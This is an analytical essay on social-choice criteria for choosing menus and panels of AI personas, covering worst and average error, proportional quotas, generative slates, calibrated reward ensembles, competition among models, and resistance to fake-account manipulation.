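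Given this reply, Rawls's argument only weakly supports worst error as a general rule for choosing personas. His principles distribute rights, opportunities and income rather than satisfaction with a product, and they favour the least advantaged members of society, who need not be the people with the most unusual tastes. A user who dislikes every persona on a menu can often use another product, and the developer can revise the menu next month. The argument is much stronger if an AI system is the only way to claim a public benefit, or if every available persona treats someone's religion with contempt. In those cases, Rawls's second and third conditions support a ceiling on error at the point where service becomes unacceptable. Below that ceiling, the developer can minimise average harm.

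### A claim in proportion to numbers

Proportional fairness gives each person an equal share of the slate. Boehmer and colleagues state the principle as a budget, in which a group of x people out of n should control x/n of the slate. Applying it doesn't require judging how much each person suffers, and a small group cannot reach the quota for a place by exaggerating its members' feelings.

But a quota of n/k gives small minorities no claim to a persona, however much their members suffer. A group that makes up 3 per cent of the population has no claim until the developer chooses at least 34 personas. Such groups can together make up a large share of the population. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people have identical preferences, and the other 500 form ten groups of 50, all far apart. With ten personas, the quota is 100 people, so none of the ten small groups has a claim.

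When there are more separate groups than personas, some group must go without under any rule. This is one defence of average error, but it doesn't show that the smallest groups should be the ones to go without. That could instead be decided by distance, using worst error, or by chance, using a lottery.

A better defence is that the quota sets a minimum, and the developer can give any remaining places to smaller groups. In this example, the core requires only one persona for the 500 people who agree. If the developer then picks the set in the core with the lowest average error, the other nine places go to nine of the ten small groups, leaving 50 people without a suitable persona. But the stricter condition mPJR+ entitles the 500 people to five personas if the pool has enough that fit them, so at least five small groups, or 250 people, go without.

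The 500 people would need the four additional personas on a panel with equal votes, but not on a menu. The objection to quotas is therefore most serious when a developer applies a rule designed for panels to a menu.

### Which criterion for which use?

When choosing a menu of personas, the developer mainly has to decide how badly it is willing to serve anyone. A sensible rule is to set a ceiling on error, minimise average harm among the sets that stay within it, and then check for blocking coalitions. The ceiling can still exclude a better set. Suppose it is 15, and the best permitted set leaves 300 people with an error of 14. Another set would fit those 300 perfectly but leave one person with an error of 16. The ceiling rules out this second set, so 300 people get a much worse fit to spare one person a slightly worse one. If an error of 16 is merely inconvenient, the developer should raise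 the ceiling or let that person write a custom prompt.

For a panel that estimates public opinion, each group's share of the population matters most, so the developer should use mPJR+ or a random draw and weight each persona by the share of people it represents. This fails when a few people account for much of the total. Suppose 980 of 1,000 customers spend £10 a month and the other 20 spend £500, for an average of £19.80. With 20 personas, the quota for a place is 50 people, so the panel need not include a heavy spender, and without one it would estimate an average of £10. Adding one heavy spender with a weight of 2 per cent would correct the estimate.

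Weights change how much influence each persona has, but they cannot add views that no persona holds. In Example A, personas at 0 and 10 would get weights of 45 and 55 per cent, with the 100 people at 30 counted as if they were at 10. The panel's average would then be 5.5, while the true average is 7.5. Weights of 25 and 75 per cent would correct the average but understate the group at 0 by 20 percentage points. With only these two personas, no choice of weights can represent the tenth of the population at 30.

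A slate should also reflect how many people hold each view, since readers may take the space given to a view as a sign of its popularity. But popularity is a poor guide when a decision affects some people much more than others. Suppose a city is considering whether to expand its car-free streets, and 4 per cent of residents have limited mobility. A proportional slate of five statements need not include their objections, although a reader deciding the question would want to know them. The developer could reserve a statement for the people most affected and print each view's share of the population beside it.

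For safety tests, the range of personas matters more than their shares, but the personas must represent people who could exist. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can produce many different answers without covering the positions that people actually hold. Range is the wrong priority for finding faults that appear only occasionally in conversations with ordinary users. If such a fault appears in 2 per cent of those conversations, testing 25 ordinary personas in one conversation each would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it. If the developer spread the 25 across all possible traits and only two were ordinary, the chance would be 4 per cent. A test programme therefore needs many ordinary personas as well as unusual ones.

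### Writing new statements for a slate

The selection rules so far choose from a fixed pool of candidates. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues instead have a language model write statements that people might agree on. They use one kind of query to predict how well a statement would represent a given person, and another to generate a new statement that represents some part of a group as well as possible.

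For 100 people and five statements, the quota is 20 people per statement. The method uses a query to find the statement with the greatest twentieth-highest score. It assigns that statement to 20 supporters, removes those people and repeats the process with the rest. If the queries are accurate, the slate satisfies balanced justified representation (BJR), which means that if at least 20 people would all give some statement a score of θ or more, at least one of them is assigned a statement that they score at θ or more. The guarantee covers every statement that anyone could write, not only those in a fixed pool.

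The researchers tested the method on opinions about abortion policy. They wrote the slate using the views of 100 Americans, then asked another 100 to rate the statements assigned to them. In the second group, 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is a strong result for a slate of five, but the 16 people who gave lower ratings would be too few to claim a statement even if they all held the same view.

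Boehmer and colleagues extend the guarantee to imperfect queries. If predicted scores can be wrong by up to β, and new statements can score up to δ below the best possible, the guaranteed score falls by 2β + δ. They prove that no method can do better in general. On a six-level scale with β and δ both equal to 1, a group that would unanimously give a statement a 6 is guaranteed only that one member's assigned statement scores at least 3. If the model also misjudges how many people support a statement or how long it needs to be, a group must be larger than its quota to qualify for the guarantee.

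The PROSE system had the highest average score on all four datasets tested, which were three sets of drug reviews and one public discussion about improving a city. Its averages ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 out of 6. However, between 5 and 19 per cent of the sampled alternative statements still gave some group a valid objection. GPT-4o produced both the slates and, using a different prompt, these scores, so the results show how well the slates satisfied a model of the users rather than the users themselves.

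### Matching how people split

A set of reward models can reflect disagreement without anyone identifying groups. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) give each reward model a weight. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer the first of two answers, reward models with 70 per cent of the total weight should prefer it too. The set is ε-pairwise calibrated if the average squared difference between these two shares is at most ε.

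A small set can achieve this approximately. Suppose a developer could copy the preferences of m randomly chosen annotators and give them equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one answer, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − p) / m ≤ 1 / (4m)

Ten annotators would give a typical error of at most 16 percentage points, and 25 would lower that limit to 10. In practice, nobody observes an annotator's full preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set is NP-hard. Halpern and colleagues therefore add reward models one at a time, training each on the error that remains. Their sets were better calibrated than the best possible single reward model.

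The researchers propose three ways to use such a set. A system can show or merge every model's answer, choose the model that best fits a user's stated preferences, or draw a model at random according to the weights. Calibration supports the random draw most directly. It gives much less assurance to a user who wants a model that fits, because different populations can produce identical shares. As with panels weighted to match survey totals, every share can be right even if no model in the set matches any real person's combination of views.

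Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply proportionality to the answers of a single model. If 51 per cent of people prefer one answer and 49 per cent the other, standard training without a penalty for departing from the original model leads it to give the first answer every time. Their condition, population-proportional alignment, requires:

probability of an answer ≥ α × share of people who rank it first

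With α = 1, the model gives one answer 51 per cent of the time and the other 49 per cent. Pairwise comparisons don't fully reveal how many people rank each answer first, so the method estimates which shares are consistent with the data. A developer can adjust the method to favour an answer that beats every other in a majority vote.

The condition counts only first choices, so it can miss a good compromise. If half the population ranks A first, half ranks B first and everyone considers C almost as good, a model with α = 1 never gives C. Drawing answers in proportion to users' preferences is also a poor substitute for offering a menu of answers. Suppose 60 per cent of users want one answer and 40 per cent want another. A model that draws answers in those proportions gives users the answer they want 52 per cent of the time on average (0.6² + 0.4²). Always giving the majority's answer would satisfy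 60 per cent of users, and a menu with both answers would satisfy everyone.

### When no single model fits

A user may do well with several models even if none of them fits the user's goals. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) describes a doctor who consults medical models sponsored by different drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, and the models' goals average out to the doctor's own.

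More generally, the theory requires some weighted combination of the models' goals to be close to the user's. Competition between providers can then give the user nearly as good a result as a perfectly aligned model would. In one version, this works even though the user chooses a single provider after a trial period, because providers compete for that user's business. The researchers also found that, across a wide range of OpinionQA questions, the best combination of language models was closer to people's answers than any individual model was.

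Letting users blend personas can change which ones a developer should choose. In Example A, if each person uses only the nearest persona, personas at 0 and 30 leave the 450 people at 10 with an error of 10. But a blend of two thirds of the persona at 0 and one third of the persona at 30 is exactly at 10, so everyone could have a perfect fit. No blend of personas at 0 and 10 reaches the people at 30. If users can blend personas, the developer should therefore favour those at the extremes. This would help with matters of degree, such as how cautious an assistant is, but a user cannot average opposite answers to a yes-or-no question.

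The theory also gives less assurance about a menu of personas from one company, because that company controls them all and they don't compete. In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) extend the results to many users and find that the guarantee holds if providers can tailor their models to each user. If each provider must offer everyone the same model, as with a fixed persona, competition can fail completely. A provider might withhold useful information from everyone because it dislikes what some users would do with it. In their tests on OpinionQA, adding more models made it easier to approximate the preferences of demographic groups, but some groups remained harder to fit than others.

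### Who sets k?

Under a proportional rule, whoever sets the number of personas also decides how large a group must be to have a claim to one. A company that pays to test and run each persona has a reason to keep that number low. *Generative Social Choice* treats the slate size k as fixed but suggests that a developer could produce slates of several sizes and choose the one that fits best. But if the developer measures fit by an average, the gain from another persona may look too small to justify adding it once only small groups remain badly served.

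Setting the budget in words makes the threshold depend on a statement's length. Under Boehmer and colleagues' rule, with 1,000 people and a budget of 200 words, each word needs five supporters, so a 15-word statement needs 75 and an eight-word statement needs 40. Small groups can therefore get a statement included by keeping it short, although a complicated view may be hard to express in so few words.

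Developers would be more transparent if they reversed the usual order and first decided the smallest group that should have a claim. If that is 5 per cent of the population, the developer needs at least 20 personas. It can then explain openly why it cannot afford that many, or which groups will lose their claim if it chooses fewer. Users or an outside body could help set the threshold. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a jury of personalised reward models with a "democratic filtering" stage, which at least makes jury membership a public question rather than a purely technical one.

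### Views that harm others

A group can meet the quota and still want a persona that helps its members harass other people. Harsanyi would exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice from the moral calculation, though the people who hold them remain members of the moral community. He offers no complete test for which interests are legitimate, and says a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major advance.

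For personas, this suggests removing the harmful persona from the candidate pool while keeping the people who prefer it in the population. Their other preferences still count, and they can join a coalition for an acceptable persona. Removing these people would also change everyone else's claims. If a developer choosing ten personas for 1,000 people removes 120 of those people, the quota falls from 100 to 88.

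Developers should not use unusualness as a measure of harm. Halpern and colleagues define an outlying reward model by how often it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator, and show that removing the most extreme ones has a limited effect on calibration. But the limit is loose. For a set with a typical error of 10 percentage points, one version of the theorem allows the error to rise to 35 points after the outliers are removed. More importantly, a model that represents a harmless religious minority could count as an outlier under this definition, while one that represents a widespread prejudice would not. Developers need to judge each persona by the harm it would do to other people, and apply that standard equally to popular and unpopular views.

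### Fake and duplicate users

An attacker who can create accounts may be able to obtain a persona for a view that nobody holds. The cost depends on the criterion. Under worst error, one sufficiently extreme record can be enough. Under the core, the attacker needs a full quota, and the fake accounts themselves raise that quota. With n real people, f fake accounts and k personas, the Hare quota requires:

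f ≥ (n + f) / k, so f ≥ n / (k − 1)

With 1,000 real people and ten personas, a group made up entirely of fake accounts would need 112 of them to meet the Hare quota, or 101 to meet the Droop quota. A real group that is too small can add duplicate accounts, so 60 people who share a view would need only 45 extra accounts to meet the Hare quota.

Under average error, the size a group needs to gain a persona depends partly on how distant the group is. In Example A, the 100 people at 30 need 126 duplicates to gain a persona, but a more distant group would need fewer. If the developer has a fixed list of groups, worst-group error is harder to influence by numbers alone, though a few fake records can greatly change a small group's average. Recruiting a verified sample protects every criterion better than open registration, but checking identities may discourage people with stigmatised views from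 taking part.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues limit a different kind of manipulation, in which real people misreport their preferences. If a group makes up a share w of the population, lying cannot raise the probability of its favourite answer above:

γ₁ × w + γ₂, where γ₁ + γ₂ = 1 and γ₁ > 0

If γ₁ is 1, a group with a 10 per cent share can never obtain more than a 10 per cent probability, but if γ₁ is 0.5, the limit rises to 55 per cent. Neither limit protects against fake accounts, because fake accounts increase the group's apparent share w.

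Duplicates in the candidate pool can matter too. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* explains that adding near-identical answers to the training comparisons can change the rewards a model learns, even if nobody's preferences change. Copies don't affect average error, worst error or the core, because a second copy of a persona brings nobody closer to the nearest one. But under mPJR+, copies can create new claims. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people share a view and the developer chooses ten personas. If the pool contains only one exact match for that view, the group is entitled to that one, but if someone adds three copies, it is entitled to all four. Before opening the pool to outside submissions, a developer should therefore decide whether identical personas may each take a place.
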